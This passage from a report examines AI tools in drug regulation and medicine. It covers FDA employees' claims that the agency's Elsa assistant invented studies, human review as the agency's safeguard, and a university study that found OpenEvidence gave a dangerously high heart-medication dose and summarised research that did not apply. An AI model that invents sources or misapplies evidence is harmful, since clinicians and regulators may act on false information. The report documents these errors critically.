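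FDA's leaders disputed this account. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* quotes Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, as telling CNN that he had not heard those specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. A health department spokesperson told Engadget that CNN had taken FDA's information out of context and relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version.

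The complaints show that some users encountered invented sources, but neither side gave an error rate or said whether Elsa was working from a document library at the time.

In May 2026, FDA announced Elsa 4.0, with web search, better search of large document collections, and conversion of scanned pages into searchable text. The agency also combined more than 40 data sources into one platform and began connecting it to Elsa, so that staff would not have to upload documents to each chat. This saves work, but the software, rather than the person asking, may choose the document. Answers from the wrong version of a document, or from a document for the wrong product, then become more likely unless Elsa shows clearly which document it used.

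FDA's main safeguard is human review. Walsh described training, guidance and pop-up reminders to verify Elsa's output, and several people review most work before it leaves the agency. According to the Elsa 4.0 announcement, experts verify all inputs, analysis and use of the output. The effectiveness of this review depends on how quickly reviewers can find a mistake, and several reviewers could miss that a correctly cited label is out of date.

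FDA does not appear to have published accuracy figures for Elsa. It could start by running Elsa on FDARxBench, but it is unclear whether that will happen soon. Bilodeau (2026) reported in July, in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

### The model trained on FDARxBench

A model trained on label questions might make fewer mistakes than a general one. According to an FDA announcement, Altman's team fine-tuned such a model on part of FDARxBench, but its scores do not appear to be public, and it is not among the ten models in the FDARxBench paper.

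AskFDALabel's history is a reason for modest expectations of specialized models. Its developers fine-tuned models for the first version, but the second uses Llama 3.1 70B without extra training. The F1 score for deciding whether drugs can harm the heart rose from 0.728 with the first version's 13-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.931 with the second version. The search method and model size also changed, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning is useless. But a specialized model can quickly fall behind newer general ones, so any results for Altman's model should include a comparison with a current general model.

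### Errors in clinical use

OpenEvidence is a medical search tool that answers doctors' questions and cites its sources. The company claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it. A 2026 University of Wisconsin–Madison study combined a review of earlier research with the team's own questions about drug treatment. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that the tool made mistakes in dosing a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose, and answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarizing research that did not apply.

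The second error is harder to catch because the research was real, so a doctor who checked only that the citation existed would find nothing wrong. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a post from a Wisconsin health librarians' association, notes that earlier research had largely overlooked errors in how the tool summarizes its sources. The study's lead researcher, Jessica Bergsbaken, advises using AI tools alongside other resources.

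The researchers chose particular questions, so their examples show that serious errors occur but not how common they are. A high exam score doesn't measure how common they are either. On September 8, 2026, the day the university publicized the study, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA.

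MedQA's exam questions don't test whether a system finds the right source, applies it to the right patient and summarizes it correctly. OpenEvidence also released three new models for clinicians that day, after the Wisconsin study appeared. Asking the new models the study's questions would show whether they still make these mistakes, and a larger random sample of doctors' real questions would show how often they make other mistakes.
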